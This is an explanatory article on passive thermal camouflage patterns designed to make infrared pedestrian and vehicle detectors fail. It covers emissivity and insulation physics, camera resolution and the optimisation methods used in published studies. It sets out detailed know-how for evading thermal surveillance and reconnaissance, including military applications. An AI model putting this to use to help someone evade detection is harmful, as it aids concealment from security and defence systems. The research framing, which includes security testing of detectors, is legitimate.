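# Passive thermal camouflage against infrared object detectors

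## Thermal cameras, detectors and passive camouflage

Passive thermal camouflage is unpowered material that changes how a person or vehicle appears to a thermal camera. Insulating cloth and metal foil are simple examples. Since 2022, researchers have arranged such materials in patterns computed by an optimisation program to try to make a detector miss the person or car behind them. A detector is a neural network that searches an image for objects and draws a box around each one it finds.

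Thermal cameras work in total darkness and cope well with fog and smoke. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous navigation, surveillance, search and rescue, and defence reconnaissance as uses for detectors that work on thermal images. Cadillac offered the first car with thermal night vision in 2000. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) explains that in reconnaissance, a thermal image can expose a vehicle under paint or foliage through the heat of its engine, exhaust, tracks or sun-warmed panels. Researchers who design camouflage against these detectors have different motives. Most of the team behind *AdvDyn* work at China's National University of Defense Technology and want military equipment to survive longer on the battlefield. Other groups present their patterns as security tests of the detectors in cars and surveillance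 systems.

### What a thermal camera records

An ordinary camera records sunlight or lamplight reflected by a scene. A near-infrared security camera does the same at wavelengths just beyond red, and at night it usually supplies its own invisible light from small LEDs. A thermal camera works at wavelengths more than ten times longer, about 8 to 14 micrometres. Objects at everyday temperatures emit this radiation themselves, so the camera needs no lamp.

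Emission is only part of what reaches the camera, because every surface also reflects some thermal radiation from its surroundings. Narayanan, Ramanagopal and Narasimhan (2025), in *Dual Band Thermal Videography*, write the signal from a surface as a weighted sum:

signal = ε × U(T_object) + (1 − ε) × U(T_surroundings)

Here U(T) is the signal an ideal emitter at temperature T would produce, and ε is the surface's emissivity, the fraction of that ideal radiation it emits. A surface with an emissivity of 1 sends the camera only radiation from its own heat, while one with an emissivity near 0 mostly reflects thermal radiation from its surroundings.

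Near room temperature, U is almost a straight line, so averaging the temperatures directly gives a fair estimate of the apparent temperature, which is the temperature a camera infers from all the radiation leaving a surface, both emitted and reflected. *MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie et al., 2026) gives an emissivity of about 0.90 for industrial ceramic and about 0.15 for polished aluminium. If a plate of each material is at 30 °C in surroundings at 10 °C, the ceramic has an apparent temperature of about 28 °C and the aluminium about 13 °C.

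The camera has no direct way to correct the error. Operators almost always enter a single emissivity for the whole image, according to *Material-Segmented Per-Pixel Emissivity Correction for Thermographic Anomaly Detection* (2026), and FLIR's camera software records a preset of 0.95. Any material with a different emissivity gets a wrong temperature, so the image shows a sharp edge where the material ends, even if the actual temperature doesn't change there. These false readings are a nuisance for people who inspect old buildings with thermal cameras, but foil camouflage depends on them.

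An unpowered material can change a thermal image in two ways, by altering the temperature of the outer surface, as insulation does, or by altering its emissivity. Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *VisionSIM* that a thermal image depends on minutes to hours of earlier sunlight, contact and conduction, which affect surface temperature. For example, a warm hand leaves a print on a desk that the camera still detects after the hand has gone. A visible-light image, in contrast, changes as soon as the lighting does.

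The final thermal image has one grey channel instead of three colour channels, and stronger radiation gives a brighter pixel, as *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) describes. Its resolution is often low, and the cameras in three of the studies below range from 160 × 120 to 640 × 480 pixels. Printed colour patterns can hide people from detectors in visible light, but hot or cold materials cannot simply reproduce those patterns in infrared, as *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) points out.

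### How a detector reads the image

For each candidate object, a typical detector outputs the position of a box, the probability that the box holds an object, and a score for each class, such as person or car (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*). One-stage detectors such as YOLOv3 do this in a single pass over the image, while two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first pick out promising regions and then classify them. Both types then discard every box whose confidence score falls below a chosen value, called the confidence threshold.

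That threshold affects whether a pattern counts as successful. Chen and colleagues set it at 0.3 in their physical tests, while Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) set it at 0.7 in *Infrared Invisible Clothing*. A pattern that lowers a person's score to 0.5 would succeed at the 0.7 threshold but fail at 0.3.

Detectors learn to recognise people from labelled images, and in this field the images often come from the same source. Zhu and colleagues used a public FLIR collection of 10,228 thermal images from streets and highways in Santa Barbara, California. They trained their detector on only the 1,011 images with people more than 120 pixels tall. Several later studies used the same collection or its successor. Much of the evidence therefore concerns detectors trained on images of Californian streets in which pedestrians appear large and clear.

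An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a network give a wrong output. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the use of such inputs against a trained network an evasion attack. The attacker usually picks a score to lower, here the probability that a box holds a person. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect that score, changes the pixels to lower it, and repeats. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) surveyed 94 attacks in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* and found no consensus on why networks are so easy to fool. One explanation they report is that tiny changes, each harmless alone, add up over thousands of pixels.

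A digital attack changes an image's pixels directly. In a physical attack, the attacker can change only the object in front of the camera, and the effect has to work at different distances and angles and despite the camera's limits. NIST adds that detectors are harder to attack than networks that only label a picture, because the attack has to defeat many overlapping boxes of different sizes.

### Two aims of thermal camouflage

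Conventional thermal camouflage brings a target's apparent temperature close to that of its background, so that neither people nor machines can pick it out by contrast. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) names two familiar materials for this: aluminium composites, which are cheap and have low emissivity, and silica aerogel, a very light insulator. The method rarely hides a person completely because, as Zhu and colleagues note in their clothing study, people have to breathe and their breath is warm.

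Adversarial camouflage instead aims to lower the detector's score, and may leave the target in plain view or even add contrast. In a software test, Chen and colleagues varied the grey level of a patch on images of pedestrians. The background had a grey level of about 0.7, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. A patch at 0.6, the level that conventional camouflage would use because it is close to the background, hid 34.78% of the pedestrians from the detector. A white patch hid 60.39% and a black one 82.44%.

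A guard watching the screen would still notice a human figure with odd dark blocks on its chest, so adversarial camouflage is useful only where a network decides alone or chooses which images a person sees.

The two aims overlap in practice. A cold patch of any shape hides part of the body, and a detector will miss more people when less of the body is visible. A claim that the pattern itself helps therefore needs evidence that it works better than a plain piece of the same material.

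### Passive and active camouflage

Li, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *AdvDisplay*, call a method active if it uses an external power source to change an object's infrared appearance, and passive if it uses a carrier without power. They sort earlier work by material. The table follows their account, with their own device in the last row.

| Material | Studies | Class | Effect on the image | Control over radiation |
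|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerogel | 2022, 2023 | Passive | Blocks body heat | Two levels |
| Warming and cooling pastes | 2023, 2024 | Passive | Heats or cools | Two levels |
| Low-emissivity film | 2023 | Passive | Changes emissivity | Three levels |
| Small light bulbs | 2021 | Active | Heats | No temperature feedback |
| Resistors | 2021 | Active | Heats | No temperature feedback |
| Thermoelectric coolers | 2025 | Active | Heats or cools | Continuous, with feedback |

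The pastes are a borderline case of passive camouflage. They need no battery, but they cannot hold their temperature for long, so unlike foil, they camouflage for only a limited time.

Li and colleagues built an active device, so they naturally stress the limits of passive materials. A passive pattern offers two or three shades, while a powered display offers a continuous range, and if the passive pattern fails, someone has to compute and make a new one. Both criticisms are fair, but passive materials are convenient because they need no battery, wiring or controller.

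A method that works through emissivity can be passive or active. Chen and colleagues built a passive version of their patch from aluminium foil and insulating tape. They built another version from 24 small cells whose emissivity changes when a voltage of up to 2.5 volts, positive or negative, is applied. This makes the second version active, although it neither heats nor cools anything.

### How studies measure success

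The most common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of targets that the detector misses. Suppose a camera records 100 frames of a person. Without camouflage, the detector finds the person in 90 of them. With the pattern, it finds the person in only 27 of those 90 and still misses the person in the other ten. Li and colleagues would count the 63 newly missed frames out of the original 90, an ASR of 70%. In their clothing study, Zhu and colleagues divided all misses by all frames, which here would give 73%. Two studies can therefore report different rates for the same result.

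If the same person wears a plain sheet of the same material and the detector finds the person in 60 of the 90 frames, the sheet alone has an ASR of 33%, and the design of the pattern accounts for only the remaining 37 percentage points. Researchers call such a sheet, or a random arrangement of the same material, a control pattern. Without one, a high ASR shows that something hid the person, but not whether the computed design contributed.

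Average precision (AP) does not require choosing a threshold. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real targets that it finds. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. AP is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, so a successful pattern reduces it. AP and ASR can differ on which detector a pattern affects more. When Chen and colleagues tested their pattern in software, AP was 14.36% for Faster R-CNN and 37.77% for YOLOv5, a one-stage detector, which suggests that the pattern worked better against Faster R-CNN. However, the ASR was higher for YOLOv5, at 81.18% compared with 59.57% for Faster R-CNN.

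The result also depends on what the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the network, including its internal parameters, and can therefore calculate exactly how each change affects the score. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and read the outputs. Li and colleagues used a black-box attack that relied only on the detector's confidence scores.

Transfer is a pattern's effect on detectors it was not optimised for. It is probably the most practical of these measures, since a person in camouflage seldom knows which detector is in use.

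### From light bulbs to emissivity

The first physical attack on a thermal pedestrian detector was active, using small light bulbs as heat sources. In 2021 Zhu and colleagues began with a patch in which the program could set every pixel freely, and in software it cut the accuracy of YOLOv3 by 74.57%. They abandoned it because no real heat source could reproduce its fine grey noise. They then filmed a single small light bulb, found that its warm spot followed a smooth bell-shaped curve, and let the program choose only the positions of 22 such spots, which cut the number of adjustable values nearly a thousandfold. In software, the new patch lowered AP by 64.12%, compared with 29.69% for a blank patch and 25.05% for random noise.

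They then built the pattern as a cardboard square 35 centimetres wide that a person holds in front of the body. Volunteers walked the same path three times, once with the bulb board, once with a blank board and once with nothing. The 20 videos, half of them indoors, covered distances of 3 to 15 metres and gave 1,853 frames for each condition. The bulb board lowered AP by 34.48% and the blank board by 14.91%. The design itself therefore accounted for about 20 percentage points of the drop in real filming, compared with 34 in software. The blank board presumably lowered AP because any board at chest height covers much of a person's warm outline.

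The pattern optimised on YOLOv3 at first transferred weakly to two other detectors, lowering the AP of Cascade R-CNN by 11.60% and of RetinaNet by 25.86% in software. A new pattern optimised against three detectors at once lowered their AP by 35.28% and 46.95% in software, and by 21.67% and 25.17% on a real board.

The bulb board needed batteries, worked mainly from the front, and glowed. In 2022 Zhu and colleagues replaced the bulbs with blocks of aerogel on clothing, which made the method passive and wearable. In *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, Wei, Yu and Huang (2023) used a program to set the shape of a patch of insulating material and its position on the target. Other groups tried pastes and low-emissivity films, also in 2023, and Li and colleagues returned to powered devices in 2025. In 2026 two teams turned to emissivity. Huang and colleagues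 argued in August that temperature is an unreliable basis for camouflage because sunlight, wind and the target itself keep changing it, while differences in emissivity remain stable. They tested that idea only in simulation. In October Chen and colleagues presented foil patches and switchable cells, which they had filmed on real people indoors and outdoors.

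## What heat physics allows a passive pattern to look like

A passive pattern can change its apparent temperature using insulation, low emissivity or sunlight. Dark paint absorbs more sunlight than pale paint, so it gets hotter by day.

All three methods depend on conditions the designer doesn't control. Insulation works only when the air is colder than the body, foil only when its surroundings are at a different temperature from the foil, and paint only in sunlight. Short calculations show how strong each effect can be and when it disappears.

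### Emitted and reflected radiation

Written out with temperatures, the earlier sum of emitted and reflected radiation gives the total leaving each square metre of an opaque surface:

M = eσT⁴ + (1 − e)σT_env⁴

Here e is the emissivity, T is the surface temperature, T_env is the temperature of the surroundings the surface faces, and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Kelvins (K) are the same size as degrees Celsius but are counted from absolute zero, so 293 K is about 20 °C. The same e appears in both terms because a surface absorbs and emits equally well at a given wavelength, and an opaque surface reflects whatever it does not absorb.

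Air also absorbs and emits a little infrared, so *Effects of Ambient Temperature and Relative Humidity on Subsurface Defect Detection* includes a third term for the atmosphere between object and camera. Clear air makes little difference over the tens of metres that matter here.

A larger simplification is that σT⁴ adds up radiation at all wavelengths, while the camera detects only the band from about 8 to 14 micrometres. For accurate work, *Emissivity Correction Changes the Maintenance Decision* replaces σT⁴ with a signal function calibrated for each detector and lens. The equation above is still a good approximation of what the camera measures at everyday temperatures.

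Suppose a surface is at 305 K (32 °C). Part of it has an emissivity of 0.95, typical of skin and ordinary paint, and part has an emissivity of 0.15, like polished aluminium. The table gives the apparent temperature of each part in three surroundings.

| Surroundings | Emissivity 0.95 | Emissivity 0.15 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 293 K, a room or a mild overcast day | 304.4 K | 294.9 K | 9.5 K |
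| 305 K, as warm as the surface | 305.0 K | 305.0 K | 0 K |
| 260 K, a clear sky | 303.2 K | 268.3 K | 34.9 K |

The surface stays at 305 K in all three rows, and only the reflected part changes. Near room temperature, multiplying the difference in emissivity by the temperature gap between the surface and its surroundings gives almost the same apparent temperature differences as the full calculation. For the first row, that is 0.80 × 12 K, or 9.6 K. Repeating the full calculation for the 8 to 14 micrometre band alone also gives about 9.6 K.

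The rule agrees with a measurement on the switchable patch that Chen and colleagues built. Voltage changes the patch's emissivity by 0.32, and their thermal images showed a steady difference of 2 to 3 °C between cells in the two states, as the rule predicts if the patch was 6 to 9 K warmer than its surroundings. A good camera can detect a 2 °C difference between neighbouring cells, but the contrast is far weaker than that between the black and white squares of a digital test.

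### How cold the sky looks

The 260 K in the last row may seem extreme, but astronomers have measured skies that cold and colder. Holzlöhner, Kimeswenger and colleagues (2020), in *Bolometric night sky temperature and subcooling of telescope structures*, studied the problem because the steel frames of telescopes radiate heat to the sky at night, cool below the air around them and blur the images of stars. From an atmospheric model of Cerro Paranal, a high, dry observatory site in Chile, they derived a formula for the effective temperature of a clear sky, counting all wavelengths:

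T_sky = T_air − 45.75 + 6.52 ln(PWV) + 0.00025 θ^2.5

PWV is the depth of water, in millimetres, that would form if all the vapour overhead condensed, and θ is the angle from the vertical in degrees. With air at 293 K and a PWV of 7 millimetres, the sky straight overhead has an effective temperature of 260 K, and the sky at 60° from the vertical is 7 K warmer. Across the range of humidity studied, the sky overhead was 25 to 50 K colder than the air.

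The sky looks even colder to a thermal camera because the atmosphere is unusually transparent between 8 and 14 micrometres, so less of the radiation in that band comes from warm air near the ground. *Measurement of sky clarity using FIR radiometers* reproduces Idso's formula for clear-sky emission in this band. For air at 293 K with moderate humidity, the formula gives about a third of the radiation of an ideal emitter at air temperature, which corresponds to roughly 235 K. If the surface in the table faced straight up under such a sky, its two parts would appear to differ by about 50 K, the only case here where the all-wavelength equation is badly off.

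*High-temperature infrared camouflage with efficient thermal management* (2020) shows the effect on a real material in a laboratory test of low-emissivity camouflage. Zhu, Li and colleagues, a different team from the one that built the bulb board, placed a centimetre of aerogel on a heating stage and covered it with a thin film whose emissivity in the camera's band was about 0.08. Indoors, with the stage at 873 K, the film's surface was at 410 K and the camera read 310 K. Outdoors on a clear night, with the stage at 623 K, the surface was at 353 K and the camera read 248 K (−25 °C).

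The air that night was about 12 °C, so a surface at 80 °C could look like −25 °C only if it reflected something much colder than the air. Solving the equation for the temperature of the surroundings gives about 230 K, close to what Idso's formula predicts for the sky. Holzlöhner and colleagues warn that reflected sky can also make a telescope's metal frame look too cold in a thermal camera, and recommend measuring it only after closing the dome.

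The effect is weaker on a vertical surface because sky fills at most half of its view. If the surface in the table were a car door facing half clear sky at 260 K and half ground at 293 K, the difference would be about 21 K. Polished foil reflects like a mirror, so its brightness depends on what lies in the mirror direction, and a small tilt can replace the reflected sky with a warm wall.

### Does emissivity contrast survive changes of temperature?

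Huang and colleagues based their simulated patch, MEC-Patch, on the claim that emissivity contrast stays stable from −20 to 50 °C. They calculate each material's brightness from emission alone, eσT⁴. In that model, a rise in temperature multiplies the radiation from every material by the same factor, so ceramic with an emissivity of 0.90 always emits six times as much as aluminium with an emissivity of 0.15.

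Leaving out reflection amounts to assuming that the surroundings are at absolute zero. For the surface at 305 K, the emission-only model gives apparent temperatures of 301 K for the part with an emissivity of 0.95 and 190 K (−83 °C) for the aluminium. The contrast would be 111 K, more than ten times the 9.5 K that the full equation gives with surroundings at 293 K.

Huang and colleagues argue that a vehicle's own emission dominates reflection in typical driving conditions because the vehicle is warmer than its environment. That is true of paint and skin. *Selective Thermal Emission and Infrared Camouflage Based on Layered Media* (2023) makes the same simplification for human skin, with an emissivity of 0.97, and puts reflection at about 0.8% of emission. The equation above gives about 2.5%, which is still small. Aluminium, however, reflects more than it emits. At 305 K in surroundings at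 293 K, it emits 74 watts per square metre and reflects 355, so more than four fifths of what the camera receives from the metal is reflected.

With reflection included, the difference between two materials at the same temperature is

M₁ − M₂ = (e₁ − e₂)σ(T⁴ − T_env⁴)

The claim is therefore right when the surface and its surroundings warm up together, because the contrast in apparent temperature hardly changes if the gap between them stays the same. But if the gap closes, the contrast disappears at any temperature, and if the surroundings become warmer than the surface, it reverses. For example, if a car whose panels are still at 283 K after a cold night enters a garage at 293 K, the aluminium cells appear about 8 K warmer than the ceramic ones, and the camera records the pattern as a negative. A simulation that omits reflection cannot produce this reversal, so the success rates for MEC-Patch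 in simulated snow, desert and night scenes do not account for this risk.

Materials researchers usually treat a fixed emissivity as a limitation. *Thermal camouflage based on the phase-changing material GST* explains that a conventional low-emissivity coating can match only one background temperature. *Color-thermal multispectral camouflage with VO2-based dynamic regulator* tests a film whose emissivity changes as it warms. Near air temperature, the film has a high emissivity, like its background, so the two look alike. As the object heats up, the emissivity falls, and a covered area at 100 °C appears to be about 50 °C.

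Emissivity is still a reasonable choice for a pattern. A warm person in a cool room, or a car roof under a clear sky, provides the temperature gap that foil needs. The effect is probably steadier than a heating paste's, but its strength depends on the weather and the direction the surface faces.

### Insulation on a cool day and a hot day

In a steady state, the heat that flows through an insulating layer equals the heat that leaves its outer face:

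k(T_b − T_s)/d = h(T_s − T_a)

T_b is the temperature of the body underneath, T_s that of the outer surface and T_a that of the air. The layer has thickness d and thermal conductivity k, a measure of how easily heat passes through it. The coefficient h describes how readily the surface gives up heat, in watts per square metre for each kelvin of difference. Solving for the outer surface gives

T_s = T_a + (T_b − T_a)/(1 + hd/k)

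Zhu and colleagues report a conductivity of 0.017 watts per metre per kelvin for their aerogel. If a 5-millimetre layer covers skin at 33 °C and h is 10, which is reasonable for nearly still air with radiation included, then hd/k is 2.9. The outer surface is then warmer than the air by about a quarter of the temperature difference between skin and air.

On a 10 °C day, the surface settles at 15.8 °C, 17 °C colder than bare skin, and appears on camera as a strong dark area. As a rough check, the calculated heat flow of about 58 watts per square metre is close to the 50 watts per square metre that *Visual and thermal camouflage on different terrestrial environments based on electrochromism* uses for the heat a human body gives off.

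On a day at 32 °C, the same layer settles at 32.3 °C, less than a degree below bare skin, and the dark area disappears. At 38 °C, the outer surface would be at about 36.7 °C, warmer than the skin it covers. This is why aerogel clothing fails in hot weather, and a better insulator cannot fix it. Doubling the thickness on the cool day lowers the surface only from 15.8 to 13.3 °C, because the surface cannot get colder than the air. On the hot day, there is almost no temperature difference to exploit. The layer also stops nearly all heat from leaving the skin, so the wearer warms up.

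Adding a low-emissivity cover to insulation strengthens the effect, but the surface gets hotter because it radiates less heat away. In the indoor test by Zhu and colleagues, polished steel on aerogel reached 427 K, while their film, which emits strongly between 5 and 8 micrometres, outside the camera's band, stayed at 410 K. The extra cooling is useful at such temperatures, but less so for a person in a jacket, where radiation is weaker and moving air carries away much of the heat.

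### Paint and sunlight

The third method works through colour. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, printed coloured patterns on foam boards, 1.2 metres wide, and placed them on car roofs, so that sunlight would warm the dark areas more than the pale ones. They describe the surface temperature with this formula:

T_surface = (αG/(εσ) + T_ambient⁴)^(1/4)

G is the power of the sunlight on each square metre, α is the fraction the surface absorbs, and ε is the surface's emissivity. α is given as about 0.9 for black and 0.2 for white. Under this formula, a surface warms until its extra thermal radiation balances the sunlight it absorbs.

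It has no term for convection, the heat that moving air carries away. With 800 watts of sunlight per square metre, air at 25 °C and an emissivity of 0.9, the formula puts a black board at 112 °C, hotter than boiling water, and a white one at 51 °C. Adding convection gives a different balance:

αG = εσ(T⁴ − T_a⁴) + h_c(T − T_a)

In a light breeze, with h_c at about 15 watts per square metre per kelvin, the black board reaches 59 °C and the white one 33 °C, so the contrast falls from 61 to 26 °C. In almost still air, with h_c at 5, the contrast is about 44 °C. The formula also assumes the sky is as warm as the air, which raises the calculated temperatures further.

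This error does not necessarily spoil the pattern, because Long and colleagues based their infrared image on measurements instead of the formula. They photographed printed colour gradients with a visible and a thermal camera at the same time and trained a small network to predict the thermal grey level of each colour. The photographs were of real boards, so they already reflected the effect of heat lost to the air. However, Long and colleagues took them under stable lighting, and the network's only input is colour. It therefore predicts the same grey level for a black square on a still, sunny afternoon, when the square will be much warmer than its neighbours, as on a windy one, when it will be only slightly warmer.

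Long and colleagues write that the thermal pattern should remain visible in both sunny and cloudy weather because solar radiation is present in both. Some sunlight does get through cloud by day, but the pattern's contrast depends on how much. If thick cloud reduces sunlight to 100 watts per square metre, the black and white boards differ by only about 3 °C in the same breeze.

At night the pattern disappears. With G at zero, their formula gives every colour the temperature of the air. The colours also differ little in emissivity, since ordinary industrial paint, even white, usually has an emissivity above 0.9, according to Holzlöhner and colleagues. Under a clear night sky and in a light breeze, a painted board facing upwards would cool evenly to about 7 °C below the air temperature. It would appear to the camera as a plain cool square, which may still hide part of the roof but would not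 show the computed design.

### How much detail a surface can hold

A digital image has 256 grey levels, and a program can give any of them to any pixel. Most passive patterns have only two or three, because each insulating or low-emissivity material adds one level. Huang and colleagues list 26 industrial materials, with emissivities from 0.04 for aluminium foil to about 0.90 for rubber, but having more materials helps only to a limited extent because many levels must fit into a small temperature range. On a surface 12 K warmer than its surroundings, the whole list spans about 10 K in apparent temperature, and the ceramics, at 0.84 to 0.86, differ by only about a quarter of a kelvin. Sun-heated paint can provide more levels because a printer can mix any shade, but only while the sun is shining.

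Insulation brings a surface's temperature closer to that of the air, and foil brings its apparent temperature closer to that of the surroundings. A person is usually among the warmest things in the scene, so both materials can make an area look darker than bare skin but not brighter. Brighter areas need an energy source, such as sunlight or the chemical reaction in a heating paste.

A passive pattern also changes over time. Holzlöhner and colleagues estimate how long a plate takes to follow a change in conditions by dividing its heat capacity per square metre by h. By this estimate, a steel plate 10 millimetres thick takes a little over two hours in gentle air. A foam board 5 millimetres thick stores so little heat that it responds in about 20 seconds in a light breeze, so a sun-heated pattern on foam fades within a minute of a cloud covering the sun. In the outdoor test in *Visual and thermal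 camouflage on different terrestrial environments based on electrochromism*, wind left the samples with uneven temperatures.

Heat also flows sideways, from warm parts of a pattern to cold ones, and blurs the edges. The distance over which this happens is roughly

L = √(kd/h)

where k is the conductivity of the sheet and d its thickness. A good conductor spreads heat far before the air can remove it. Holzlöhner and colleagues derive the formula for telescope frames, along with another for how much of a temperature pattern survives. If the heating varies smoothly and repeats every P metres, the remaining share of the contrast is 1/(1 + (2πL/P)²). The table applies both formulas to thin sheets, with h at 15 and a pattern that repeats every 10 centimetres.

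| Sheet | Blur length L | Contrast that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium, 1 mm | 9 cm | 3% |
| Steel, 1 mm | 5.5 cm | 8% |
| Plastic foam, 5 mm | 0.3 cm | 96% |

The foam figure is rough because the formula assumes that the sheet is the same temperature all the way through, but the difference from metal is still large. Black and white stripes painted directly on a steel roof would largely blur together in a thermal image, while the same stripes on a foam board would stay sharp. The foam in CDUPatch therefore keeps the thermal pattern sharp as well as holding the print.

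Sideways heat flow does not blur a pattern of different emissivities the way it blurs a heated pattern. Even if the metal under a foil pattern has a uniform temperature, the thermal image will show a sharp edge where the foil ends. Chen and colleagues name these sharp edges as the main advantage of using emissivity rather than heating, and the small number of emissivity levels as the drawback.

Heat also flows sideways in electrically powered patterns. Li and colleagues built a display with 81 cells, each 4 centimetres wide, that can be set to any temperature between 20 and 50 °C, but a hot cell still warms the cold one next to it. They therefore added an optimisation penalty that grows with the temperature difference between neighbouring cells. In software, this penalty cut their measure of heat transfer from 0.412 to 0.187, while the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 59.6% to 56.7%. A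 second penalty, on electricity use, lowered the ASR to 48.2%. They also put insulation between the cells of the physical device because smoother patterns only partly solved the problem.

### Pixels on target

Even a sharp pattern is useless if the camera cannot resolve it. The number of pixels across an object is

N = Hf/(pD)

where H is the size of the object, D its distance, f the focal length of the lens and p the width of one pixel on the sensor. A thermal camera of the kind that drones carry might have pixels 12 micrometres wide behind a 9.1-millimetre lens. At 8 metres, the longest distance in the main physical tests by Chen and colleagues, such a camera would show a person 1.7 metres tall as about 160 pixels high. A block 5 centimetres wide on the person's chest would cover nearly 5 pixels, enough to show its shape.

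With a small phone camera of 160 × 120 pixels and a field of view about 55° wide, each pixel covers about 5 centimetres at 8 metres. The person is only 33 pixels tall, and the block shrinks to a single pixel.

Li and colleagues saw this effect in a test with a camera of this resolution. As a volunteer with the display moved from 1 metre to 5 metres away, the ASR fell by 54.5 percentage points, to about 42%. They attribute the drop to the camera's low resolution. The arithmetic supports this explanation, since with the same field of view, a cell 4 centimetres wide covers about 6 pixels at 1 metre but little more than one at 5 metres.

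For cars, the distances are longer but the patches are larger. Long and colleagues report that their boards worked from drones up to 90 or 100 metres away. At 100 metres, the drone camera described above would show a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide as about 34 by 14 pixels, and their 1.2-metre board as about 9 by 9 pixels. A camera needs roughly two pixels in each direction to show one element of a pattern reliably, so the board could display a grid of about four by four elements, however fine the printed design.

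## How patterns are computed within thermal limits

A passive thermal pattern has two or three shades, and from a distance a camera may resolve only a few dozen of its elements. Designers therefore search among the patterns a material can produce for the one that most lowers the detector's score. Their methods differ mainly in how they describe that set of patterns and how they search it.

### The optimisation problem

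*Thermal Topology Collapse* states the problem in a form that also fits most of the other studies:

θ* = argmin over θ in Ω of E[ s( t( x ⊕ θ ) ) ]

Here θ is a list of numbers that describes a pattern, such as the position of each patch, and Ω is the set of patterns the material allows. x ⊕ θ is a thermal image x with the pattern drawn onto the target, t is a random change such as a rotation or added noise, and s is the detector's confidence that the target is there. E is the average over images and random changes, and argmin gives the θ that makes this average smallest. Because a program can't try every possible change, it estimates the average by applying L random changes to each of N images and averaging the N × L scores.

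Averaging over many images yields a single pattern for all pedestrians. Wei and colleagues instead compute the shape and position of a single insulating patch separately for each image, which is an easier problem. *Thermal Topology Collapse* presents its pattern as the first universal one for infrared pedestrian detection and classes the 2022 aerogel clothing as made for single instances. That seems wrong, because Zhu and colleagues had already averaged the clothing's score over all their training images.

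The studies also differ in what they optimize. Wei and colleagues lower the highest confidence among all the boxes in the image. That would not work in a street scene with bystanders, so *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* counts only boxes that overlap the camouflaged person. Chen and colleagues use the detector's internal features instead of its final score, aiming to make the person's features resemble those of the background and differ from those of the same person without a patch. Their printed formulas do this only if the quantity they call similarity is a distance.

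In visible light, a program can adjust the colour of every pixel to lower s, and a printer can reproduce the result fairly well. For a thermal patch, the same program would produce intermediate greys that a two-level material cannot show. Rounding each pixel to black or white afterwards changes the pattern so much that it may no longer work. Rounding during the search fails because the program relies on the gradient, which is the change in score for a tiny change in each value. A tiny change almost never switches a rounded pixel from black to white, so the gradient is almost always zero and doesn't show how to improve the pattern.

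Wei and colleagues show what remains to choose by writing the altered image as

x_adv = x(1 − M) + cM

M is 1 where the patch covers the target and 0 elsewhere, and c is the patch's image. A designer of printed patches can choose c freely. In a thermal image, the choice of material fixes c at a nearly uniform grey, so only M is left to design.

### How few patterns a material allows

A patch of 3 × 3 cells has 256⁹ possible patterns if each cell can take any of 256 grey levels, and 2⁹, or 512, if each cell can take only two. If the dark cells also have to form one piece, joined along their edges, only 218 patterns remain. The table compares these numbers with the sizes of two real designs.

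| Patch | Levels per cell | Possible patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 256 | 4.7 × 10²¹ |
| 3 × 3 | 2 | 512 |
| 3 × 3, dark cells in one piece | 2 | 218 |
| 8 × 6, as in the foil patch | 2 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 20 × 20, as in the aerogel clothing | 2 | 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ |
| 80 × 60 | 256 | about 10¹¹⁵⁶⁰ |

The last row is the kind of patch a program could use if thermal materials behaved like ink. Chen and colleagues start from a random image of 80 × 60 pixels and average it in blocks of 10 × 10 to get their 8 × 6 grid.

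Two-level patterns are a tiny fraction of all grey patterns, but the 8 × 6 grid still has far too many to test one by one. A computer could test all 512 patterns of the small grid in seconds. At a million patterns per second, the 8 × 6 grid would take about nine years.

### Choosing each cell of a two-level grid

For the aerogel clothing, Zhu and colleagues had to decide for each of 400 cells whether to insulate it, which makes it dark, or leave it bare. They used a method called Gumbel-softmax, which replaces each yes-or-no choice with a probability that the program can adjust smoothly. If π₁ is the probability that a cell is bare and π₀ the probability that it is insulated, the cell's brightness during optimisation is

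y₁ = exp((g₁ + log π₁)/τ) / [exp((g₀ + log π₀)/τ) + exp((g₁ + log π₁)/τ)]

g₀ and g₁ are random noise, redrawn each time, and τ controls how close the result is to pure black or white. If π₁ is 0.6 and the two noise terms are equal, the brightness is 0.60 when τ is 1, an unusable mid-grey, and 0.98, almost white, when τ is 0.1, the value used for the clothing. Because of the noise, the cell is closer to white in 60% of draws and closer to black in the other 40%, so the detector receives many nearly two-level patterns. The gradient is no longer zero because y₁ still changes smoothly with π₁. After the optimisation, the program rounds every cell to 0 or 1.

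Chen and colleagues add a shortcut called a straight-through estimator. The test image is exact because the detector receives the fully rounded pattern. The gradient calculation ignores the rounding, so the direction of each improvement is only approximate.

Zhu and colleagues minimise the detector's score plus 0.1 times the average probability that a cell is insulated. The second term saves material and lets the clothing breathe, with little loss of effectiveness. Adding it reduced the insulated share from 52.0% to 47.3%, while the drop in the detector's average precision (AP) in software shrank from 89.2% to 87.7%.

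Clothing adds another constraint, because cloth is cut into pieces and bends when worn. The program therefore tiles the 20 × 20 pattern, cuts out random pieces 10 to 30 cells wide and warps them before pasting them onto images of pedestrians. This favours patterns that work wherever the cloth is cut.

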